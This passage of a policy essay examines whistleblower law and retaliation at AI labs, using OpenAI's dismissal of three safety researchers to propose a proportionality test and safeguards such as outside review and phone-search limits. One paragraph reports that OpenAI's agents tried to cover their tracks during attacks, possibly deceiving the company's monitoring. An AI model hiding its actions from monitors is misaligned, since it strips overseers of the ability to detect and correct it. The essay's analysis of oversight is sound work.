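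The rules on proof may matter more to the whistleblower than the size of the penalty. As under section 211, once she shows that her report probably contributed to the decision against her, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons. California applies the same test to reports under its general statute, and in 2022 the state's Supreme Court confirmed that employees do not have to prove the employer's stated reason false.

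In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. If a court found that her concerns were a protected report and contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired her anyway. It would not have this burden if the concerns were not a protected report.

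### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect AI workers nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger falls below SB 53's threshold of deaths or damage.

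The bill also covers security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about foreign spies is the kind of report this provision describes. The provision would let employees criticise a lab's security without having to show that the lab had broken a law.

A worker who proved retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Employers could not use confidentiality, non-disparagement or arbitration agreements to remove these rights. The limit on arbitration agreements matters because many employers require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator, and federal law largely prevents states from banning the practice.

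The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections. Congress does not appear to have passed any of them. Any that have not passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, and Democrats will then take the majority, as Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Grassley's bill may be easier to revive than most because it has sponsors from both parties.

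Sayidali and her co-authors consider it the strongest proposal but think all three leave gaps. They want Congress to fill those gaps with tools from other federal whistleblower laws, and to design the protections around the ways AI companies keep insiders quiet. They point out that Congress passed the main whistleblower laws for finance only after the Enron collapse and the 2008 crisis. The Institute for Law & AI wanted any federal law to create a hotline or a government office to receive reports, which Grassley's bill does not do. An employee might be more willing to report a model's design flaws to an office that could understand them and keep them secret.

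### Public disclosure in Europe

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers a wider group than either California law. It protects contractors, job applicants, volunteers, shareholders and former employees, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee in Dublin or Paris could report a failure to do so. The European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reports in November 2025.

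The directive protects someone who goes public in three situations:

- she has reported to a public authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, which normally means three months
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage
- she has reasonable grounds to expect retaliation if she goes to an authority, or to think that it is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because someone may destroy the evidence

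These conditions come close to what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for in 2024: protection for employees who publish after other channels have failed. The directive also reverses the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify its decision.

The main limitation of the EU's whistleblower directive is that it covers breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, but not every danger. An American working in San Francisco generally could not rely on it. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers Google DeepMind's staff in London and protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger. In some cases it also protects employees who go to the press.

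### Should telling a private safety group be protected?

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote about OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang before he knew what they had shared or with whom. Nolan quotes him as saying that California protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who tell the press or private third parties. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought the law "probably shouldn't" protect them. He added that this did not make the dismissals right.

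His reading of the law seems correct. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 list the people an employee may tell, and neither list includes METR, Redwood Research or Ryan Greenblatt, the former Redwood researcher who received some of the Signal messages. Korbak could argue that OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate and that he was doing his job. That might show that he broke no company rule, but it would not make METR a government agency or an OpenAI manager.

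The main argument against protecting such disclosures is that they could expose trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI warns that an overly broad law would let companies obtain rivals' model weights and methods by hiring the rivals' employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals reproduce it. A private researcher who receives the information may not have promised the lab to keep it confidential, whereas a government office can be legally required to protect it.

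Greg Casar took the other side. He described the three as apparent whistleblowers and said OpenAI had fired them for sharing information with a safety group. There is a good case for his position. Few officials can judge whether a model's hidden reasoning is dangerous, while METR's staff do similar work for a living. Reporting to the government may also achieve nothing if the danger breaks no law. Bullock's own institute lists among SB 53's limitations that it doesn't protect public disclosure, even when there is imminent danger.

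Bullock's argument is most convincing against a general right to send a lab's secrets to any private group the employee trusts. It is weaker when the recipient is an evaluator that the lab has already given access and that has agreed to keep its secrets, because the trade secret risk is much smaller and the lab has accepted that the evaluator needs to know what went wrong. Even the EU directive would not protect every such conversation. Its preamble mentions disclosures to civil society organisations, but the employee would still have to meet one of the three conditions for going public.

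### A claim based on earlier warnings

The three researchers would have a better claim if they had warned someone inside OpenAI before it fired them. Their work on model monitoring, safety cases and the Hugging Face investigation probably makes them covered employees. Any of them who told a manager that OpenAI was breaking its safety framework, or had failed to report an incident on time, would have made a protected report. Section 1102.5 applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so it can cover people whose work was to investigate them.

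There may have been something of this kind to report. OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during the summer's attacks, according to NPR. If that deceived OpenAI's monitoring and materially increased catastrophic risk, the company may have been required to tell the state within 15 days. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. But no public evidence shows that any of the three told a manager about a violation. The law would not protect them for arguing that models' reasoning should be readable unless they tied this to a broken rule or a specific catastrophic danger.

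A case against xAI may show how such a claim works. Devin Kim, an engineer on its chatbot Grok, sued in June 2026, alleging that the company had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety and discriminatory bias (Berg, 2026, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). According to a law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, the company dismissed him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his safety findings to its leaders. SB 53 was not yet in force when he was fired, so he probably has to connect his warnings to violations of other laws.

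Who had to prove what would largely depend on which claim the three brought. If they sued over what they told METR or Greenblatt, the special burden on the employer would not apply, because those disclosures were not protected. California employers can generally dismiss staff without a good reason, so OpenAI might win even if its account of the misconduct were wrong.

If they could prove an earlier internal warning, they would have to connect it to the dismissals. Timing would help, because California presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report under the general statute, although the employer can rebut the presumption. If they made that connection, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired each of them anyway.

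In Wang's case, OpenAI would have to either disprove her account or show that it dismisses people who open an executive's email by mistake and report it within minutes. In Balesni's case, it would matter whether other researchers had kept their jobs after sending edited documents to outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing, so the company would need other records from the time to show why it dismissed him.

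OpenAI might not have to prove that the disappearing Signal messages contained secrets, but it would have to show that suspicion alone would have led it to fire an employee who had never raised a concern. The missing messages make that harder to prove, and under this standard the doubt would count against the company.

The three dismissed OpenAI employees do not appear to have sued. They have a year from their dismissals to complain to California's Labor Commissioner, and longer to go to court. If they signed arbitration agreements, a private arbitrator might decide the case, and their former colleagues might never learn what evidence OpenAI had.

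## How to tell protection from suppression

A dismissal can be lawful and still silence people. Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably have no legal claim over what they told METR, but that does not settle whether OpenAI was protecting its secrets or punishing critics. Telling the two apart takes a broader test than the law provides, and the companies that got this badly wrong are the best guide to what that test should cover.

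### The cases side by side

| Case | What set it off | Target | Means | Was silencing people the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | A hidden device | Insider | Lawful | No |
| OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, 2026 | A suspected leak | Insiders | No court has ruled | Disputed |
| OpenAI's dismissal of Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A document sent to outsiders | Insider | No court has ruled | Disputed |
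| OpenAI's exit agreements, until 2024 | Leaving the company | Insiders | No court has ruled | Yes |
| OpenAI's subpoenas, 2025 | Campaigning, and suspected links to Musk | Outsiders | Lawful tool, very broad requests | Disputed |
| Anthropic's report on a Claude user | A message about a rifle and Amodei | Outsider | Lawful | No |
| Anthropic's threat monitoring | Fear of violence, and protests | Outsiders | No sign of illegality | No evidence of it |
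| Rockwell and Ed Bricker, 1987 | Talking to a newspaper | Insider | Violated his rights | Yes |
| Alyeska and Charles Hamel, 1990 | Leaked documents | Outsider and his inside sources | Deception, probably some crimes | Yes |
| EDF and Greenpeace, 2006 | Expected protests | Outsider | Criminal hacking | No, EDF's staff wanted its plans |
| HP's leak inquiry, 2005–06 | Leaks from the board | Insiders and journalists | Impersonation | No, HP wanted the leaker |
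| eBay and the Steiners, 2019 | Critical articles | Outsiders | Criminal stalking | Yes |

Whether a company's methods are legal is a poor guide to whether it is suppressing criticism. EDF's consultants committed a crime to learn what Greenpeace was planning, but Greenpeace went on campaigning. OpenAI's exit agreements looked like ordinary contracts, yet they kept many former employees quiet for years.

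Companies also tend to pursue insiders through outsiders' communications. Alyeska went through Hamel's telephone records to find his sources, and HP obtained the records of nine journalists to identify one director. When OpenAI checked its own employees' phones, it could also read messages from the people they chatted with, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had never agreed to this.

Intention is the hardest item in the table to establish, and in the disputed cases it may stay unknown. A workable test therefore has to rely mostly on facts an outsider could in principle check.

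### Six questions

Judges in many countries use a method called proportionality to decide whether an intrusion is justified. They ask whether its aim is legitimate, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would have worked as well, and whether the benefit is worth the harm. Ethicists have proposed similar conditions. Drawing on just war theory, the philosopher Kevin Macnish argued in 2014 that surveillance also needs a proper authority behind it and must distinguish legitimate targets from other people.

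The closest legal precedent concerns a Romanian engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer read private messages he had sent from a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that Romania's courts had not properly protected his privacy. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the court, reports that the judges split eleven to six and that the Romanian courts had never identified the specific aim of the monitoring. The question is difficult even for specialists, since a smaller panel of the same court had found the monitoring reasonable the year before.

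The judges did not forbid employers to monitor staff. They set out what national courts should check, as summarised in the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017):

- whether the employer gave clear notice in advance
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, and how many people saw the results
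- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content
- whether less intrusive methods were available
- what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the aim it had declared
- whether the employee had adequate safeguards

The ruling binds European governments, so it helps Google DeepMind's staff in London far more than OpenAI's in San Francisco. It also leaves out two things that mattered at eBay and HP: what provoked the company, and who gave the order. With those added, the test for a lab's security measure has six questions:

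1. Did the person's conduct set off the measure, or their opinion?
2. Did the lab target only people connected with that conduct?
3. Would a narrower measure have worked?
4. Who decided, and were they the people being criticised?
5. Did the lab use what it learned only for the purpose it had given?
6. Did the person know the rules beforehand, and could they answer the accusation before someone uninvolved?

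The first question matters more than the others. eBay's executives were angry about articles, and careful procedure would not have made it acceptable to send investigators after the people who wrote them. HP did have a leak, so its inquiry began legitimately. It went wrong on almost everything that followed, because HP obtained the records of people who had leaked nothing, used fraud to get them, and put its ethics lawyer in charge of the search.

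Conduct is hard to separate from opinion when the conduct is itself speech, such as sending a document to an outside researcher. A useful test is whether the lab would have done the same to an employee who sent a similar document to a former professor for comments on the mathematics. If not, it acted because of the recipient or the message. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act requires nuclear companies to meet a very similar test when a worker complains of retaliation.

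A bad answer to one of the later questions usually means the lab should change the measure. Several bad answers suggest that the stated reason may be a pretext, though a hurried and careless investigation can produce similar answers.

### The AI labs' measures under the test

The recorder case is the easiest to classify as protection. Hiding a recording device is conduct rather than speech. OpenAI investigated the person its cameras had filmed near the room, then handed the case to the FBI. Alfozan can contest the evidence at a public trial.

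OpenAI's exit agreements clearly fail as a security measure, and we can judge this without knowing what Altman intended. OpenAI demanded silence from everyone who left, whatever they had done. Confidentiality terms were enough to protect its secrets, so a promise not to criticise the company added nothing to its security.

Anthropic's report on the Claude user passes the first three questions, since the man had reportedly named a target and claimed to own a rifle. It does worse on the fourth, because the company had a conflict of interest, and on the sixth, because the company withheld the messages from the police. These are faults in how Anthropic reported him, but they don't make the report suppression.

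Rerouting an executive around a protest also passes. There is too little public information to judge the rest of Anthropic's monitoring. The job advert that listed activism as a threat is a bad sign on the first question, but nobody outside the company knows how many people it tracks, why it adds them to the list, or whether it ever removes them. There is also too little information to judge its quarrel with Cathedral. Anthropic was deciding a dispute it was part of, but it is not reported to have done more than criticise the startup in public.

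Some of the requests in OpenAI's subpoenas are easier to defend than others. The requests about Musk and Meta were relevant to a real lawsuit, and the company could justify them at least in Encode's case. The requests for every donor and for all messages about SB 53 fail on the third question, because OpenAI could have asked only about money from Musk. They also come close to failing on the first, since what the recipients had in common was that they had campaigned against the company's plans. The subpoenas do better on the sixth question than most of the measures in the table, because the nonprofits knew exactly what OpenAI wanted and could object in writing, though at some cost.

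Aschenbrenner's dismissal is harder to judge. By his account, which thezvi reports, he had shared the brainstorming document six months earlier. The only confidential material OpenAI identified in it was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, which he said was already public. OpenAI also called him unforthcoming because he could not remember whom he had sent it to. If all this is right, the leak was trivial and the company's real objection was probably to something else.

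OpenAI could have had more than one other motive for dismissing Aschenbrenner. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story in The Information, described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous autumn. They also reported that OpenAI had dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time for alleged leaking. No report connects Izmailov with the memo about foreign spies, which slightly supports OpenAI's claim that it was looking for leaks. Without the documents, outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right.

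The 2026 dismissals began with conduct, because somebody had apparently given The Information details of Astra's design. The public record does not answer the second, third and fourth questions. OpenAI has not said whether investigators asked to see the phones of everyone who knew the design or only of people with friends at safety organisations, a difference that matters a great deal. It reportedly had a narrower tool, a version of ChatGPT for tracing leaks, but nobody has reported whether it tried that first. OpenAI has also not named the person who approved the phone checks. If that person had also approved Astra's design, an internal critic of the three researchers was judging them.

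OpenAI looks bad on the fifth question because, by the researchers' accounts, an inquiry into a press leak ended in dismissals over other things. An employer can act on misconduct that it finds by accident, but a wide search of private messages will show that almost anyone has broken some rule. That is why the European judges wanted the results used for the declared aim.

It probably fails the sixth question too. In their open letter, the researchers wrote that OpenAI's policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", according to Bot Mutiny. If so, Korbak could not have known the rules in advance. The three also say they never shared confidential information outside the company, Constantin reports, and there is no sign that anyone independent has examined either side's account. OpenAI says its investigation was thorough, and it may have been, but OpenAI was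 also the accuser, so the investigation was not the same as a hearing.

### Five thieves in a staff of 5,000

The second question, whom a measure targets, is partly a matter of arithmetic. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff and five of them are stealing secrets. Its screening software catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which would be very good performance for a tool meant to predict intentions. The software would flag four of the thieves and about 50 innocent people. Only about one in 13 of the people flagged would be a thief, because innocent employees outnumber thieves by 999 to one. If there were only one thief, the software would still flag about 50 innocent people and would have a 20% chance of missing the thief.

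The software is still useful. It has narrowed 5,000 people to 54, and a discreet look at their download records might clear most of them in a day. But appearing on the list is weak evidence against anyone, and a lab that suspended all 54 would be wrong about 50 of them.

Now suppose that 200 innocent employees talk privately to outside safety groups, and the lab starts flagging everyone who does. Two of the 200 were probably on the list already, so the number of innocent people on it rises by 198 to about 248. If none of the thieves talks to safety groups, the lab still catches four, and thieves fall from about 7% of the list to under 2%. People who talk to safety groups are 4% of the staff but now make up about four-fifths of the innocent people under suspicion.

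A more careful lab would count contact with a safety group as one warning sign among several. If that raised the chance of a false alarm for the 200 employees with such contact from 1% to 10%, the software would flag 20 of them instead of two, and the total number of innocent people flagged would rise only from 50 to 68. But anyone who talked to a safety group would then be ten times as likely to face an investigation as a colleague who didn't, and staff would work that out fairly quickly.

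The best case for the lab is that the fifth thief, the one the software missed, is posing as a worried researcher and now gets caught. The lab then catches one more thief but raises 198 more false alarms. That might be a fair trade if a false alarm means a quick check of some records, and a terrible one if it means a meeting with security and a request to unlock a phone. The advantage also would not last, because a spy who learns of the rule can avoid safety groups without losing anything. A safety researcher can avoid them only by doing the job badly.

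OpenAI has not said whether it considers such contact suspicious, but colleagues who believe Balesni's account of his exit call will act as if it does.

### Spies, mixed motives and stolen weights

A spy working as an engineer at a lab could, on suspecting that investigators were closing in, send the Attorney General a complaint about safety testing and then call everything her employer did next retaliation. The employer would face the same heavy burden of proof as one that had punished a real whistleblower, even if its managers had acted honestly.

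Protecting whistleblowers does less damage to security than it might seem to, because the law protects the report, and copying a model's weights is not part of making one. A lab with a record of the copying could easily meet its burden of proof. If it only suspects an employee, it can still take away her access to the weights, although she might claim that this was also retaliation. The hard case is a real spy who has left no evidence and has also reported a real danger. The lab may have to keep paying her for some time, which is expensive, but it can still deny her access to secrets.

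One possible test is why the person disclosed the information, and European judges do consider motive. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist documents about the tax affairs of PwC's clients. PwC dismissed him, and a court fined him €1,000. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights decided in his favour, partly because he had not acted "for profit or in order to harm his employer", according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Victory for whistleblowers*. A paid agent would not meet that requirement.

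Good faith was only one of six criteria. The others were the channel Halet used, whether the documents were authentic, the public interest in them, the harm to PwC and the severity of his punishment. The judges declined to define "whistleblower" in general and made protection depend on the circumstances of each case, according to the summary on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. They accepted his going to the press even though PwC had broken no law, which would be relevant to AI researchers worried about work that is legal but dangerous. They still treated publication as a last resort, according to the legal research site Lexploria. ETUC's *Halet v Luxembourg (no. 21884/18)* notes that they also thought dismissal combined with a criminal conviction would deter other whistleblowers.

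Motive is a poor way to tell a whistleblower from a spy, except in clear cases like a paid agent, because most people have several motives. Hamel wanted money and the union at Kerr-McGee wanted to win a vote, but regulators still found substance in what both reported. The preamble to the EU's whistleblower directive calls a person's motives for reporting irrelevant, and what counts is whether she had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. A lab can learn more from what an employee took and whom she gave it to. An employee who describes a skipped test to a regulator has not behaved like a spy, even if she acted partly out of anger at her boss.

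The most serious objection is that a theft could do far more harm than a false alarm. A lab can apologise to an employee it wrongly investigated, but it cannot get stolen weights back, and the thief could remove any safeguards the lab had built into the model. On this view, preventing one theft justifies 50 or even 250 false alarms, and whether narrower measures would work matters little.

Under the principle of proportionality, a graver danger justifies a greater intrusion, but only if the intrusion reduces the danger. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights, or capping how fast data can leave the building, guards against theft whatever the thief's motives or friendships. Reading researchers' private messages does much less to stop anyone from copying a file. The leaks that led OpenAI to investigate its safety staff concerned a design and a planning document, and nobody accused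 those researchers of taking weights.

Silence can also do irreversible harm, including to the lab, if nobody voices a warning like the one that preceded the Hugging Face breach and a worse accident follows.

The objection does justify acting quickly. A lab that sees an unexplained transfer of model files should cut the employee's access within minutes, even on evidence far too weak to dismiss her, because it can restore the access a week later if she has a good explanation. Her reputation would be much harder to repair after a public dismissal, so dismissal requires much stronger evidence, and the lab usually has time to collect it once she can no longer reach the weights.

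## Safeguards for frontier labs

When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, it had a published policy against retaliating towards staff who raise concerns, and it denies having broken that policy. Nobody outside the company can check the denial, so the most useful safeguards are rules that produce evidence an outsider could examine.

### What the labs promise now

OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. OpenAI (2026) issued the current version on 12 January. It covers contractors, whom California's whistleblower laws leave out, although contractors should normally report to their own employer first. It applies to any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers or society, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Staff can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line", and OpenAI says it cannot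 see data that would identify them. They can also go to a government agency or Congress without telling the company.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two working days and to send an update within 30 days. It may follow up 30 to 45 days after an investigation into retaliation to ask the person who complained whether anyone has punished them. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

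OpenAI has a weaker process for safety concerns than for misconduct. It investigates misconduct formally, but when someone reports a dangerous model, its compliance department and relevant experts only consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can then pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. The two employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach had already taken their concerns to executives, who decided that testing had to move fast. Under this process, the compliance department could have concluded that the right people had made the decision and closed the case.

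OpenAI staff can report misconduct to the company's security investigators, among others, and those investigators may lead the inquiry that follows. OpenAI counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of "non-approved communication channels" as misconduct. The office that receives an employee's complaint could therefore also investigate her for discussing it on Signal.

The policy names only public bodies as outside authorities, though an appendix for EU countries explains when the law protects disclosures to the media or civil society groups. In its summary of the policy, OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still prohibit unless the law protects the disclosure. A researcher in San Francisco can learn from these documents that she may call the Attorney General, but not whether she may answer a question from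 METR.

Anthropic released its whistleblowing policy around December 2025. The company says it considers employees legally protected from retaliation if they report internally that it is breaking its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI could not tell which law this protection rested on, or how far the whistleblowing policy covered research partners and contractors.

Other labs have disclosed less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, xAI answered that it had a policy but did not publish it, and the Chinese lab Z.ai preferred not to answer. In December 2025, AIWI found that four of six major AI companies published no policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond when asked whether they would publish theirs. At that time, OpenAI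 had not committed to publishing how many reports it receives or what comes of them, though doing so would take almost no effort.

### Auditors under the White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord's signatories accepted in September. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor independently assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

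On 3 December OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They committed only that they "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same January date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

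The commitments concern models, so an auditor could approve a lab's monitoring even if the lab's safety researchers were too frightened to mention a flaw in it. Each company could fix this by asking its auditor to interview staff in private and survey them every year, as the overseers at the Millstone nuclear plant did. Those overseers also reported to the regulator, and an auditor that reports only to the company is easier to ignore.

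Auditors will also need staff to explain the lab's systems, which was Korbak's job during the Hugging Face investigation. Before an audit starts, labs should therefore decide what staff may tell outsiders.

### A list of outside bodies

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A lab could do this with a short list of recipients, such as this one:

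| Recipient | What staff may share | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities, including Congress | Evidence of a suspected violation or a serious danger | No copies of model weights |
| The employee's own lawyer | Whatever the lawyer needs to advise her | In confidence |
| Evaluators and auditors under contract | Test results, incident records, monitoring data and answers to their questions | No weights, source code or customer data unless the contract allows it |
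| Other safety researchers | Published work and drafts the lab has cleared | No unreleased model designs |
| Journalists and the public | Her own opinions about risk | No confidential documents |

Someone at the lab would have to answer questions about unclear cases within, say, two working days and keep a record of the answers. If OpenAI had employed such a person in 2023, Aschenbrenner could have asked about his brainstorming document before sending it, and both sides would have a record of the answer.

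Employees should discuss work with evaluators on a channel that keeps records, which would protect honest employees as well as the lab. They should not have to use that channel for complaints about the lab, because the lab's managers could read them. They need to be able to take those complaints to a lawyer or a public authority.

A lab should write its list of permitted conversations into its employment contracts, so that an employee it dismisses for having one can rely on the list in court or arbitration. An auditor can check whether the lab answers questions about the list on time. These safeguards take some staff time and slow conversations with outside colleagues.

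### Review before discipline

Rockwell planned to dismiss Ed Bricker before anyone had checked his complaints about the Hanford plutonium plant. To prevent this, a lab could require an independent review before it disciplines anyone who has raised a safety concern in the past year. Rockwell drew up its plan ten months after Bricker first contacted a congressional investigator, so a shorter period, such as the 90 days in which California presumes retaliation, might miss similar cases.

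The board's independent directors would choose the reviewers, who might be retired judges or employment lawyers with no other work for the lab. The lab would give the employee a written charge and send the reviewer its evidence. The employee could respond, and the reviewer would decide within 14 days whether the lab would have punished a colleague who did the same thing but had never complained. Nuclear companies already face much the same test under section 211.

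In the meantime, the lab could cut off her access to secrets but would keep paying her, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggested in 1996. Few companies would give an outsider a veto over dismissals, so the lab could still overrule the reviewer, but its executives would have to explain their decision in writing to the independent directors.

If someone raised a concern anonymously, the lab cannot know that a review is due. It should therefore tell everyone it plans to discipline that the review exists, and let them tell the reviewer in confidence if they made an anonymous report.

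The direct cost is the reviewer's fee and two weeks' pay. Almost everyone on a safety team will have raised some concern within a year, so the review would apply to nearly every dismissal. That is a burden, although labs do not often dismiss safety researchers. Reviewing people one by one would be impractical in a mass layoff. Transformer mentions reports that Meta's cuts in October 2025 fell heavily on staff who reviewed products for safety and privacy risks. In a case like that, the reviewer could check whether people who had complained were more likely to lose their jobs.

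### Personal phones

OpenAI's security team reportedly asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. California's Labor Code already restricts such requests. It generally forbids employers from asking for access to employees' personal accounts and messages, except for material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. They may use that material only for the investigation or a related proceeding.

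A lab could adopt a stricter rule with four conditions:

- Investigators need evidence that links this particular person to the leak. Knowing the secret and having friends at a safety organisation would not be enough.
- A lawyer who is not working on the investigation approves the request in writing.
- The employee can take legal advice first, and refusing is not in itself a reason to dismiss her.
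- An outside examiner searches only for the subject and dates in the request, and gives the lab nothing else. Messages to lawyers, regulators and other staff who have raised concerns stay private.

The second condition responds to Hewlett-Packard's search for a leaker, in which the lawyer who should have reviewed the methods ran the search. The lab would lose some evidence under the rule, because a guilty employee could refuse, or could delete messages while waiting for advice. Investigators would still have company laptops, access records and workplace chat.

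### Threat files and the security team

Anthropic's job advert listed activism as a threat alongside terrorism. A lab should open a file on a person only for threatening conduct, such as making a threat, buying a weapon after naming a target, following an executive or trying to force their way into an office. Belonging to PauseAI or writing angry posts would not count. Security staff could still record when and where a protest will take place and how many people might come, but not their names.

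Each file also needs a deletion date, and one year after the last threatening act is a reasonable default. The man accused of firebombing Altman's house had posted that it was "time to actually act" about four months before the attack, and OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge killer's account about eight months before she killed anyone. Two cases are little evidence for choosing a period, so a threat assessor should be able to extend it by giving written reasons. The lab could delete notes on protests after 30 days. It should keep a separate log of who opened each file and why, and retain that log for much longer, because eBay's security team destroyed records that would have incriminated the team.

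The law does little to help people find out whether a lab has a file on them. California's consumer privacy law lets residents ask what a company holds about them, but it excludes most information they have made public themselves, which would make up most of a file on an activist. European data protection law covers public information too, and requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. A lab could let its auditor inspect a sample of its files, and the lab could publish how many people it tracks.

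At eBay, executives who disliked a newsletter could text the head of security directly. A lab's head of security should take orders about critics and complaining employees from a committee of independent directors, and should refuse to investigate anyone until someone has written down what danger that person poses. The chief executive could still ask for a bodyguard at any time. Directors can have their own grievances, as HP's did, so anyone the critic or leaker has embarrassed should take no part in the decision. The same rules must apply to contractors and anyone they hire, because EDF's staff got round its ban on private intelligence firms.

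### Subpoenas and exit terms

Before a lab subpoenas a nonprofit, a journalist or a former employee, a lawyer outside the litigation team should check that each request concerns the lawsuit. Six of OpenAI's nine requests to Encode might have passed this check, and the other three would have failed or become much narrower. The check might occasionally keep the lab from getting a useful document. The lab should also offer to pay the reasonable cost of replying, as the law professor James Grimmelmann suggested OpenAI could have done.

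The terms for departing employees are the easiest to change. A lab can stop asking for non-disparagement agreements, release everyone who has signed one, and promise in writing that criticism will not affect former employees' vested equity or their chance to sell it. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and dropped them in 2024. A lab can do all of this and still enforce confidentiality.

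These clauses still have force elsewhere in the industry. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical book about the company, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting the book. Transformer reports that on a London stage in November 2025, she mimed sealed lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

### What needs a law

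A lab could adopt all these rules and abandon them a month later. Writing them into contracts would make that harder, but only legislators can impose them on a lab that does not want them.

The most important safeguard still missing is a regulator that can act when staff are afraid to speak up, even if nobody has proved retaliation in an individual case. The NRC has done this with chilling effect letters and, at Millstone, by ordering independent oversight. California's Attorney General is the obvious candidate because the office already receives reports under SB 53. It would need the power to survey a lab's staff, publish the results, demand a plan to fix any problems and, if the plan fails, appoint overseers with access to the lab.

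He would also need a credible penalty. Millstone's owner accepted oversight because its reactors could not restart without it, whereas a $1 million fine would have little effect on a frontier lab. Legislators could tie fines to revenue, or let a court delay the release of a new model. An official who disliked a particular lab could abuse the power to seek a delay, so the regulator should have to publish the evidence and persuade a judge. Hiring people who understand AI would be expensive, since the labs pay them far more than a state can.

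Even with those powers, the regulator would be slow, since the NRC took more than a year to go from a letter to a binding order at Watts Bar. Congress might also override a state regulator. Transformer reported in December 2025 that the Trump administration was focused on stopping states from regulating AI.

Legislators could close several smaller gaps at the same time. They could extend protection to contractors and to employees who answer questions from an evaluator their lab has hired. They could void non-disparagement agreements for statements about safety. California could make companies pay the costs of people who defeat abusive subpoenas in state court, but helping a group in Encode's position would require a change to the federal rules.

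### The 2026 dismissals, assuming a real leak

Suppose OpenAI had adopted all these safeguards by July 2026, and one of the three researchers had sent Ryan Greenblatt unreleased details of Astra's design. No published evidence shows that any of them did.

The Information publishes its article on 1 September. Investigators use company records to find out who opened the design documents, and get perhaps 60 names, including the three researchers. They cannot ask for anyone's phone yet. They then notice that the article repeats an error from one draft, which only four people had opened, including the leaker. An outside lawyer approves a search of those four people's phones for messages about Astra since the date of the draft. At most two of the three researchers would face a search, instead of all three.

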